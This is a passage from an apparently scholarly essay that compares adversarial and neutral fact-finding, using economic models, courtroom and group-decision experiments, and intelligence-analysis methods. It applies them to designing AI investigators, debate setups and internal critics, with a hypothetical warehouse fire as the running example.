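This argument has a weak point, because the judge's verdict is also only an opinion about what looks true. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how much damage a judge's errors can do in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, a system proposes an answer to each question in a series, argues both sides, and sees only the judge's verdict. For some problems, a learner with a reliable judge makes at most *d* mistakes, but if the judge errs in *k* rounds, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner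 is shown an answer after each round, errors in *k* of those answers add about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. They also found problems that opposed debaters cannot learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters raise counterarguments in good faith to get an informative verdict from the judge, which is close to what a neutral investigator would do when challenging its own findings.

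Debate also needs questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues suggest training an AI judge on such questions, or on the verdicts of human judges who have had feedback on them. A designer with those questions could instead use them to reward a neutral investigator directly. Either system would then have to apply what it learned to questions nobody can check. The disagreement is over which skill transfers better, investigating honestly or judging others' arguments.

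The two approaches can also be combined by using opposition only in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a way to produce rewards, in which a weaker judge sees a stronger model's answer and a critic's arguments before scoring the answer. A neutral investigator could learn from such scores and later work without an opponent, but it would still lack evidence that only an opponent could bring to a particular case.

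### Dividing the search by rule

A designer could also set the amount of effort directly instead of relying on a stake in the outcome to motivate it. Michael and colleagues gave each debater up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. They note that using the same model on both sides may remove differences in skill and access to information. For a neutral investigator, software outside the model's control could require ten searches for evidence of arson and ten for evidence of an electrical fault, and reject any finding submitted before all twenty are done.

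This is a good answer to the problem of unequal wealth, and it partly answers Dewatripont and Tirole. In their model, advocates need bonuses because nobody can verify their effort. Software can count searches, but it cannot easily measure their quality. An investigator that already favours arson could run ten vague queries about the wiring. This might cut its chance of finding contrary evidence from 40 to 10 per cent, but the log would still show ten searches. An opponent with a stake in the result has a reason to search well. A designer who wants to do without that stake needs a way to measure search quality, such as planting evidence in test cases and checking how often the investigator finds it.

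Equal budgets do not always produce the most accurate decisions either. In the simplified version of Shin's model, raising the owner's chance of a successful search by 20 percentage points and lowering the insurer's by the same amount increased accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. The best panel also depends on how hard it is to get information. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite Beniers and Swank (2004) as showing that a decider should choose experts with similar preferences, close to the decider's own, when information is easy to get, and opposed experts with extreme preferences when it is hard to get. If AI makes searching easy, that favours a neutral panel, at least where everyone can reach the same evidence.

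Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model two parties who gather evidence and may withhold some of it. A cross-examiner then tries to persuade the court that the opponent is hiding something, and sometimes succeeds even when the opponent is honest. If the opponent's lawyer cannot ask further questions afterwards, cross-examination only moves errors from one side to the other, and it discourages both sides from gathering evidence, so decisions get worse. Allowing those questions reduces errors for any given evidence, although some of the discouragement remains. An AI system that lets a red team attack a finding should therefore let the investigator answer before anyone rules on the attack.

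### Two advocates built on one model

If an internal system uses the same AI model for both advocates, they will usually know and miss the same things. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) shows that this can be a reason to give them opposite sides. In its model, a decider picks two biased experts, each of whom may or may not know the truth. An expert who knows it can stay silent but cannot misreport it. Opposed experts are the better choice only when the correlation between one expert being informed and the other being informed is above some threshold.

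Suppose each expert is informed 60 per cent of the time and reveals only the facts that favour their side. If two experts share a bias and are informed independently, at least one is informed 84 per cent of the time, so they reveal favourable facts that often but never reveal unfavourable ones. If they always know the same things, the second expert adds nothing. Two experts with opposite biases reveal both kinds of fact, each 60 per cent of the time, however correlated their knowledge is. Two copies of one AI model with the same search tools are close to the fully correlated case, so it makes sense to assign them opposite sides.

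But the correlation in this model concerns only what the experts know, because an informed expert is never mistaken. The evidence in Dewatripont and Tirole's model and in Shin's is equally reliable. None of the three models includes opponents who honestly misread a document in the same way, as two advocates built on one AI model easily can. If the AI misreads a technical term in the fire brigade's log, the advocate for arson will present the misreading as proof, and the advocate for the owner will have no reason to question it.

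Shared misreadings can be added to the simplified version of Shin's model. With the better-informed owner, the opposing parties were right 90 per cent of the time and the neutral investigator 80 per cent. If one case in ten turns on a document that the AI model misreads in any role, and the decider gets all of these cases wrong, two advocates built on that model are right in 81 per cent of cases. A neutral investigator built on it is right in 72 per cent, so opposing roles inside one model add 9 points. Of the advocates' 19 errors in every 100 cases, 10 come from the shared misreading, and no bonus, budget or burden of proof applied to the same two advocates would correct them. An outside opponent who reads the documents independently and corrects half of the shared misreadings would raise accuracy to 86 per cent.

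## Laboratory comparisons of party-led and neutral fact-finding

Economic models of fact-finding assume that people search for evidence as hard as their incentives warrant. In the early 1970s, Thibaut and Walker began testing how people behave when they investigate for one side or for the court. American lawyers often claimed that every relevant fact is most likely to come out when each side has its own advocate, and this claim was easy to test.

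### Buying facts about a stabbing

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in an invented criminal case. In the case, Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something in his direction, and Adams stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allowed. The experimenters wrote further facts about the case, and eight law students rated how strongly each one favoured Adams or Zemp.

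Students playing attorneys investigated by buying facts over five rounds. Each additional fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that leftover points would raise their pay. Half were partisans, who were told to advance one party's interests and whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. Each student also learned whether the opposing attorney was supposedly partisan or neutral.

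The experimenters also controlled what share of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side. It was 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on the condition. Neutral students had no side, so for them the experimenters counted the facts that favoured one of the parties. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. The experiment ended with a questionnaire and without a verdict.

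| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Average number bought by partisans | Average number bought by neutral students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row is too large to attribute to chance. Averaged over all conditions, partisans bought 21.7 facts and neutral students 22.0. Taking a side made people work harder when they were losing, but not overall.

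The neutral students' behaviour is hard to explain with the economic models. These students lost points for every fact they bought and no verdict could earn the points back, yet they bought as many facts as the partisans did. Lind and colleagues suggest that they stopped once they felt confident about the case. Partisans with a good or balanced case stopped at about the same point, while those with a weak case kept looking because each additional favourable fact was worth more to them. Stopping when confident is sensible if the confidence is justified, but an investigator with tunnel vision becomes confident too early.

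### What reached the judge

Neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found, while partisans held back nearly everything that hurt their client. Lind and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 for an unchanged mix to 1 for favourable facts only. Neutral students averaged 0.15 or less in every condition, and partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97.

The experimenters then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys together. When the evidence was split 25–75, pairs of neutral attorneys reported it in that ratio, while pairs of opposed partisans reported about 36–64, a shift towards the party with the weaker evidence. When the facts were evenly balanced, both kinds of pair reported them as balanced.

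The shift from 25–75 comes almost entirely from the difference in how many facts each side bought. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 6.9 were favourable, and the one with the strong case bought 17, of which about 12.8 were favourable. If each had passed on only the favourable facts, the judge would have received a 35–65 mix. If both had also bought the same number, the mix would have stayed at 25–75.

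The extra search did not give the judge more facts. Adversary pairs presented between 18 and 19 distinct facts on average and neutral pairs just under 20, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the experiment did not support the lawyers' claim that partisan advocates bring out more facts.

Pairs of one partisan and one neutral attorney tilted the record towards the partisan's client every time. With the client's share given first, a 50–50 split became 60–40, 25–75 became 33–67, and 75–25 became 88–12. A designer creates the same arrangement by letting only one interested party into a neutral AI investigation. If the warehouse owner may submit evidence and the insurer may not, the investigator has to expect a record that favors the owner.

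Partisans also passed on slightly more damaging facts when they believed the opposing attorney was a partisan too. Lind and colleagues suspected that a contest made students so eager to win that they mistook some unfavourable facts for favourable ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence was on their side did let more damaging facts through. In a 1977 review of *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker's book on these experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggested instead that an attorney who expects the other side to reveal a damaging fact may do better to admit it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record.

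Under the tactical explanation, a capable opponent makes each side more candid, whereas under the wishful-reading explanation, an opponent makes each side a worse judge of its own evidence. There is some independent evidence that taking a side distorts judgement. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to a side in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions leaned substantially towards the side they represented.

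### Protection or distortion

Lind and colleagues saw the move from 25–75 to 36–64 as a protection against bad luck. An investigation finds only a sample of the evidence that exists, and that sample may happen to run against one party. Neutral attorneys pass the imbalance on to the judge unchanged, while opposed partisans reduce it. But Lind and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that when the sample is accurate, the same shift keeps the judge from seeing how strong the stronger party's case is.

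Suppose the investigation finds a 25–75 split, which the neutral record matches, while the partisans' record is 36–64. If the whole body of evidence is evenly balanced, the partisans' record is off by 14 percentage points and the neutral record by 25. If it splits 25–75, the neutral record is exact and the partisans' is off by 11 points. The partisans' record is closer to the truth whenever the weaker party's real share is above about 30 per cent.

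Chance alone rarely makes a sample of this size so misleading. If the evidence is evenly balanced, 20 facts drawn at random will split 5–15 or worse only about 4 per cent of the time, while four facts will split 1–3 or worse more than 60 per cent of the time. Protection against bad luck is therefore most useful early in an investigation, when someone might stop after a few documents.

A biased method of collecting evidence is harder to correct, because more evidence collected the same way has the same slant. More group confrontations at Outreau, for example, would not have helped the accused, who needed someone to collect evidence differently.

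The experiment could not test which reading is right, because the experimenters fixed the percentages. A partisan in the 25 per cent condition kept finding about three unfavourable facts for every favourable one, however long the search went on. Outside the laboratory, a party who keeps searching may discover that the early evidence was unrepresentative. The students seem to have assumed that their samples were representative. When asked what share of all the facts favoured their side, students in the 25 per cent condition guessed 31 per cent on average, and those in the 75 per cent condition guessed 70 per cent.

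The 36–64 figure also comes from only eight pairs. Students sat in separate cubicles, and some had no real opponent, so the experimenters had to match pairs afterwards. Nobody could respond to what the other attorney had found.

Diamond and Zeisel raised a different doubt. Each student had a single case, whereas a public defender has dozens and may give up on a hopeless one to work on another that looks winnable. A weak case could then get less effort than a strong one, which would reverse the main finding. They proposed giving each student a series of cases with different prospects. The same concern applies to an AI critic that shares one search budget across many investigations, if its instructions reward it for the number of findings it overturns. A separate budget for each case would prevent it from shifting effort away from weak cases.

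### One reader or two

An earlier experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) studied judges instead of attorneys. It used a similar tavern brawl, described in 50 short facts. Half suggested that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he had not. College students served as judges. Some of them first heard other cases in which this kind of violence was mostly unlawful, so that they would expect guilt. Then either one person read out all 50 facts, or two people sat at tables labelled "prosecution" and "defense" and read 25 each.

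For judges with no prior expectation, the number of readers made no significant difference. Judges who expected guilt were more likely to find the defendant guilty after hearing one reader than after hearing two. The gap was widest halfway through, when they had heard only the incriminating facts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount a speaker who is obviously taking a side and listen less critically to one who seems balanced.

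Both groups of judges received the same facts, and the two readers had no client, no stake and no evidence of their own, so any protection they gave came only from dividing the presentation. A designer could easily do the same inside one AI system by having separate agents present the case for and against a draft finding. The experiment also suggests that people reading a single neutral report may not examine it hard enough, because it looks balanced.

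The comparative lawyer Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, accepted these results but denied that they showed which procedure finds the truth. The judges received finished statements of fact and applied a legal rule to them, so they never had to decide whether a witness was reliable or what had happened. Their task was closer to hearing closing arguments than to hearing evidence. The case also had no correct answer, so judges who resisted their expectation of guilt may have been resisting the right conclusion.

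Damaska's main objection was that the experiment left out the inquisitorial judge, who in a European court questions the witnesses and reconstructs the story. In both versions, the student judges only listened to facts that somebody had already sorted into two opposing groups. An exactly balanced case also gives a prior expectation unusual power, since nothing else can tip the decision. In Damaska's view, the experiment showed only that, in a close case, a two-sided summing-up counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a one-sided summing-up does.

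He proposed a more realistic test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunk driver, and list every fact that a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film, perhaps with one liar planted among them. In one version of the trial, a judge would invite the witnesses to tell their stories and then question them. In the other, opposing lawyers would prepare and cross-examine them in front of a silent judge. Some judges in each version would start with a bias. Every judge would submit a list of findings, and the researchers would check it against the film.

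That design would measure accuracy, which much of Thibaut and Walker's later work did not. They also studied whether people find a procedure fair. According to Diamond and Zeisel, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial version, even though France and Germany use inquisitorial courts. Another experiment separated three features of adversarial procedure: having two attorneys, having them work for the parties instead of the judge, and letting the parties choose them. Each feature made the participants more satisfied, but observers cared only about the number of attorneys.

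This difference suggests a risk in relying on internal challenge. Onlookers may be as satisfied by an argument between two of an AI system's own agents as by a dispute between real representatives, but the people the finding affects would have more reason to notice that neither agent works for them.

### Hidden facts and clues

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) reports several years of later laboratory experiments in which each dispute had a correct outcome. Two people contested a sum of money, and a referee divided it between them. One party knew a fact that, under the referee's rule, entitled the other to the whole sum. The referee earned the most by making the correct award. In the adversarial version, only the parties could ask questions, and the referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial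 version, the referee asked all the questions and the parties could only answer.

Which version did better depended on what the deserving party knew at the start. With private information, only the party who deserved to lose knew the hidden fact, and the other had no hint of it. With correlated information, the deserving party had a clue to the fact. The inquisitorial version uncovered the fact more often and led to more accurate awards when information was private, while the adversarial version did better on both measures when information was correlated.

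In the warehouse case, suppose the owner disconnected the fire alarm the night before the fire. If the insurer suspects nothing, it has no reason to ask about the alarm, and a neutral investigator asking routine questions may do better. But if the insurer has an alarm company's invoice for an unexplained visit, it knows what to ask, and that clue matters more than its hostility to the owner. An inquisitorial referee would then take the question away from the party best placed to ask it.

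It is less clear why a referee should do better than an equally uninformed opponent. People may find it harder to evade questions from the person who will decide their case, or a neutral referee may ask broader questions.

These results support giving opponents some access to one another's evidence before they argue, as American civil courts do through pre-trial discovery. They also suggest that an AI red team may do worse than a neutral investigator when the decisive fact is missing from the shared record, because the red team has no clue to follow. An outside party often already has such a clue, as the taxi driver at Outreau did with the golf competition.

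Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, used part of the same data to study how the referees decided disputes in which the hidden fact never came out. The inquisitorial referees were more accurate, although Shin's model, in which a well-informed party's silence counts against that party, implies that an adversarial decider should do better in these disputes when one party knows more than the other. In the working paper that preceded the article, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), Block and Parker reported that the deciders did not reason about silence as Shin proposed. Adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the money equally, even though the correct award always gave all of it to one party.

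In the simplified version of Shin's model, opposing parties do better than a neutral arbitrator only because the decider treats the owner's silence as a sign of arson. A decider who ignores the silence and guesses is right in 70 per cent of arson cases and 90 per cent of accidents, or 80 per cent overall, which is no better than with a neutral arbitrator.

People may fail to make this inference because they have to estimate, during a dispute, how likely a silent party was to have evidence. Legal systems can remove the need for this estimate by placing the burden of proof on one party in advance. An AI judge could follow a similar rule if its designer knows which party is better informed.

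Competition between parties has helped decision-makers in other experiments. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had two expert witnesses compete to persuade jurors and found that the competition brought out enough truthful statements to improve the jurors' decisions.

### From student attorneys to AI investigators

The fact-buying experiment distinguishes two things partisans do. They search longer when the evidence is against them, which protects against a misleading start, and they hide unfavorable facts, which distorts the record. A designer could get the first without the second by requiring an AI investigator to run more searches on whichever explanation currently has less support, and to report everything it finds along with the number of searches on each side. Copying the partisans' ratio would mean about 27 searches on the weaker explanation for every 17 on the leading one.

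With those numbers, a reader could see that 27 searches for an electrical fault had produced only seven useful documents, while 17 searches for arson had produced thirteen. Opposing attorneys give a judge the documents but not the number of searches. This modestly favours internal challenge, since an outside party has no reason to disclose how many of its searches failed.

But the students had a much easier job than an AI investigator. Every fact they bought was true and about the case. They never had to think of a question, choose a source or spot a forged document. An AI system has to word its own queries, and the experiments don't measure how well a longer search works when the searcher's theory shapes the questions.

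The experiments also left out an arrangement that would suit many AI systems, in which the investigator asks its own questions first and then lets each party add more. Diamond and Zeisel complained that some of Thibaut and Walker's inquisitorial procedures were close to parody, because in real European trials the lawyers can question a witness further after the judge has finished. They thought the best procedure might lie between the two extremes. Block and colleagues' procedures allowed questions from the referee or from the parties, but never from both. Allowing both might combine the referee's advantage when the opponent has no clue with the opponent's advantage when it has one.

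The fact-buying experiment also does not test for shared misreadings, the main risk with two advocates built on one AI model. The experimenters used the eight law students' ratings to decide whether a fact was favourable, so it hardly mattered whether the attorneys understood the facts correctly. Two copies of an AI model could search for facts exactly as the partisan attorneys did and still pass the same misreading on to the judge.

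## Experiments on assigned dissent and rival hypotheses in human groups

The students who played attorneys in Lind and colleagues' experiment had a client, and the verdict affected the partisans' pay. An internal critic usually has only an instruction to disagree. Psychologists and management researchers have tested such critics for decades, and some of their experiments compare an appointed critic with someone who really disagrees.

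An appointed critic is usually called a devil's advocate. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having an official argue against candidates for sainthood. The official's objections were assigned dissent, which a person or system makes because a role or prompt requires it. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. The Church abolished the post in 1983, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). When it considered Mother Teresa, it instead invited the essayist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her, and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

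### The same script from two kinds of dissenter

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who wrote that account, had begun comparing the two kinds of dissent in 1998. In her first experiment, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Everyone started below $150,000, as earlier testing had predicted.

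The experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Two supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, either agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in the sincere and devil's advocate versions.

Each participant then listed their thoughts about the case. People who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position. According to the published abstract, quoted in *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?*, the sincere dissenter also changed people's attitudes more.

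Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate is less effective because the group doesn't know her real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed from a script. In three versions she was a devil's advocate, and the others either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, or knew that she believed them. In another version she made the same arguments without being assigned the role. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate, and it made no difference what people knew about the advocate's real opinion.

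The most revealing case is the advocate who believed her own arguments. Her group and the sincere dissenter's group read the same words and knew the speaker meant them. The only difference was that an experimenter had asked the advocate to speak. Nemeth suggests that the request removes the sense of courage and conviction, and that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind.

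Neither experiment measured whether people reached a correct answer. The injury case had no correct award, and a longer list of solutions doesn't guarantee a better decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, raise this doubt about studies of creativity, and add that reading a dissenting opinion may affect people differently from arguing about it in a group. The scripts also removed some advantages of a real opponent, who might have thought of better arguments than an appointed critic and could have replied to the others. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of sincerity, which is only part of what an opposing party contributes.

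### Real disagreement with and without a devil's advocate

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment that compared real and assigned dissent in discussions among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Participants worked in groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and the researchers identified confidence as an important link in the process. That fits Lind and colleagues' suggestion that their neutral students stopped buying facts once they felt confident.

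Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used the same two kinds of dissent to study groups that keep putting money into a failing choice. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three with either matching or differing preferences, and in some groups one member played devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, groups with both differing preferences and a devil's advocate showed less tendency to escalate.

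One possible explanation is that the role gives existing disagreement a place in the discussion, so that a majority cannot ignore it. This is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's second experiment, in which giving the role to someone who already disagreed removed the benefit, but the two experiments measured different things. Nemeth and her colleagues counted solutions that individuals wrote afterwards, while Greitemeyer and colleagues followed the decisions of groups that could argue freely. Less escalation is not always an improvement, since persisting with a losing investment can be sensible, and Greitemeyer and colleagues themselves discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

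Based on this result, AI designers could run a simple comparison. Suppose four of five agents blame arson for the warehouse fire and one blames the wiring. The designer could give the red-team role to the agent that already blames the wiring, then repeat the investigation with the role given to one of the other four, which would have to pretend to disagree, and compare how many errors each arrangement corrects.

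### Different opinions and different evidence

People who disagree often also know different things, which makes it hard to tell whether a decision improved because of their opinions or their evidence. To separate the two, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. There were ten facts about each candidate. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

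Except in a control condition where everyone saw everything, each member saw only some of the 40 facts about the candidates. For each of candidates A, B and D, members saw all four good points but only two of the six bad ones. For C, they saw all three bad points but only three of the seven good ones. A, B and D therefore looked better than C to most people, although the three members of a group had all 40 facts between them. Researchers call this arrangement a hidden profile. Members recorded their individual preferences, which the experimenters used to form groups that agreed or disagreed. Each group then had to reach a unanimous choice from memory.

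| Members' starting position | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Evidence divided, all favour the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Evidence divided, members disagree, nobody favours the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Evidence divided, members disagree, one favours the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the evidence | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong at first. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that started in agreement. They also mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 54 per cent, and learned more from one another. One group that started in agreement chose a candidate without mentioning a single fact. The statistical analysis supports the explanation that disagreement led to more intense discussion, which brought out more about candidate C.

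A member who favoured C helped much more, although that person had no better evidence than the others. But 16 of those 42 groups still chose the wrong candidate, while groups whose members had all the evidence never did. In this task, access to the evidence mattered more than any mixture of opinions.

The difference between 7 and 26 per cent is barely statistically significant. The experimenters also couldn't choose who would favour C, so the people who did may have differed from the others, for example by being better judges of applicants. In the original hidden-profile experiment, Stasser and Titus (1985) found no benefit from disagreement, with 12 per cent of groups succeeding where they tried to create it and 24 per cent where they didn't. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that attempt failed to produce the intended opinions, so they sorted people by the preferences they had actually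 formed.

### Assigned dissent compared with no dissent

Designers often have no real opponent available, so they need to know whether a devil's advocate is better than no challenge at all. Management researchers have studied this in strategic planning. A devil's advocate criticises a proposed plan, while in a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also offer a competing plan. Researchers compare both with consensus, in which a group discusses the plan until it agrees, or with following an expert's recommendation.

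The results mostly favour organised conflict. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk write that both techniques had improved group performance over expert-based approaches without conflict. Schwenk's *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) pooled studies to settle a dispute over which technique was better. Schwenk published a wider review in 1990, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

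Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies over fifty years and credits both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with better decisions, citing Schweiger and colleagues' 1986 comparison among others. Experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experiments also differed in their participants, who were mostly students, although Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers over time. Managers led the process in the field studies but not in the experiments.

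These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, since an appointed critic can be worse than a real opponent and still better than no critic. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that the techniques improve decisions, but point out that the improvement might come from the structure the techniques impose rather than from the dissent. If so, a good procedure for examining assumptions might work as well as a critic, and one investigator could follow it alone.

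### Arguing against one's own conclusion

A forced rival hypotheses rule is such a procedure, and simple versions of it have some experimental support. Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes two experiments by O'Brien and Ellsworth on criminal investigation. Participants read a police file and named a suspect halfway through, and almost all chose the obvious one. A stronger suspect emerged in the second half, but they still tended to suspect the first. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to explain why their suspect might be innocent, and this reduced the bias.

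When the reader who holds a theory also supplies the objection to it, the exercise doesn't depend on anyone else being sincere. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* is an interview with Schlitz in which Nemeth, despite her doubts about role-playing, speaks well of a demanding version of it. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, somebody spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then has to answer questions about them. Nemeth calls this about as close to real dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter, but she offers no controlled test of it.

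Intelligence agencies use a more formal method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, list its eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible explanations, making them mutually exclusive.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, and record the assumptions behind the ratings.
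4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses, and reconsider whether the list of hypotheses is complete.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence were wrong.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine the conclusion.

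The fifth step uses an unusual scoring rule. An inconsistent rating scores one point and a highly inconsistent one scores two, but consistent evidence scores nothing, however strong it is. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. An invented matrix for the warehouse fire shows the effect this rule can have.

| Evidence | Arson | Electrical fault |
|---|---|---|
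| The fire began beside the fuse box | Neutral | Highly consistent |
| The lights flickered that afternoon | Neutral | Highly consistent |
| Several machines were running overnight | Neutral | Highly consistent |
| An electrician passed the wiring a week earlier | Neutral | Highly inconsistent |
| The doors were locked, with no sign of a break-in | Inconsistent | Neutral |
| **Inconsistency score** | **1** | **2** |

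The method picks arson because it counts the electrician's report against an electrical fault and ignores the three pieces of evidence that support one. Suppose "highly consistent" evidence would turn up 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true, and neutral, inconsistent and highly inconsistent evidence would turn up 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If the two causes are equally common and the pieces of evidence are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives a 66 per cent chance of an electrical fault. If faults cause three times as many warehouse fires as arson does, the chance is 85 per cent.

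The scores also depend on how much the analyst trusts each source. High credibility adds 0.4 to an inconsistent rating, and low credibility subtracts 0.6 from a highly inconsistent one. An analyst who trusted the report on the doors and doubted the electrician would give both hypotheses a score of 1.4, a tie.

### Tests of the matrix

Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, received half a day's training in the method and had to use it. The others worked as they liked and received the training afterwards. The task was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew how large each tribe was, how common twelve features were in each, and which features the man had. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the Conda tribe the most likely, at 46 per cent,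 if the features are treated as independent.

The trained group chose Conda 36 per cent of the time and the untrained group 33 per cent, which is no real difference. The training made some of the work more systematic. Trained analysts were more likely to use all twelve features and to judge which were informative, and 60 per cent tested how much changing an assumption would affect their conclusion, compared with 4 per cent of untrained analysts. But trained analysts were less consistent. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only three used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts.

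Most trained analysts also ignored the fifth step, with only five relying on inconsistent evidence alone and 19 counting supporting evidence too. The task's figures suggest that an AI system would not get more out of the method, even though software can force it through every step. If the analyst treats a feature value as inconsistent when fewer than half of a tribe share it, and highly inconsistent when 10 per cent or fewer do, the Acanda, Bango and Conda tribes all score 7. The Dengo score 9 and so come last, although they are the second most likely. Ties were common among the trained analysts too, with 20 of the 25 giving at least two tribes the same rank.

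The missing base rates are just as damaging. The Acanda make up only 5 per cent of the population, and their probability under Bayes' theorem is 8 per cent. An analyst who interpreted all twelve features perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would rank them most likely, at 36 per cent. An AI investigator would do better to estimate how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis and let software combine the estimates, though they would still reflect its misreadings of the evidence.

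Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent in the trained group and 154 per cent in the other. The trained group's average error was 26 percentage points, compared with 21 in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The trained analysts were much better at judging which features were useful, but the analysts who judged usefulness best were no more accurate about the tribe.

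Mandel and colleagues found that simple arithmetic helped more. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and averaged the results across all 50 analysts, which cut the error by 61 per cent. Averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme answers. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random numbers. The analysts had worked alone, so this modestly favours independently prompted agents over a matrix that one agent fills in.

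The task gave the analysts every hypothesis and all the evidence, so it could not show whether the method helps people think of a neglected explanation or look for evidence of it. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. That is a fair objection to the scoring, but the first step, listing the hypotheses, was trivial here, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed all four tribes. At Outreau, the hard part was testing the competing explanation and looking for evidence of it.

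Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, came closer to testing the search for evidence. They gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them ask six questions from a list of 24, half about incriminating information and half about exonerating information. Some students learned the method and the others received general information about biases. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias towards guilt for the method to correct. The students also seem not to have applied the method properly. Because every student had learned about either biases or the method, the experiment can't show whether that information had made them careful.

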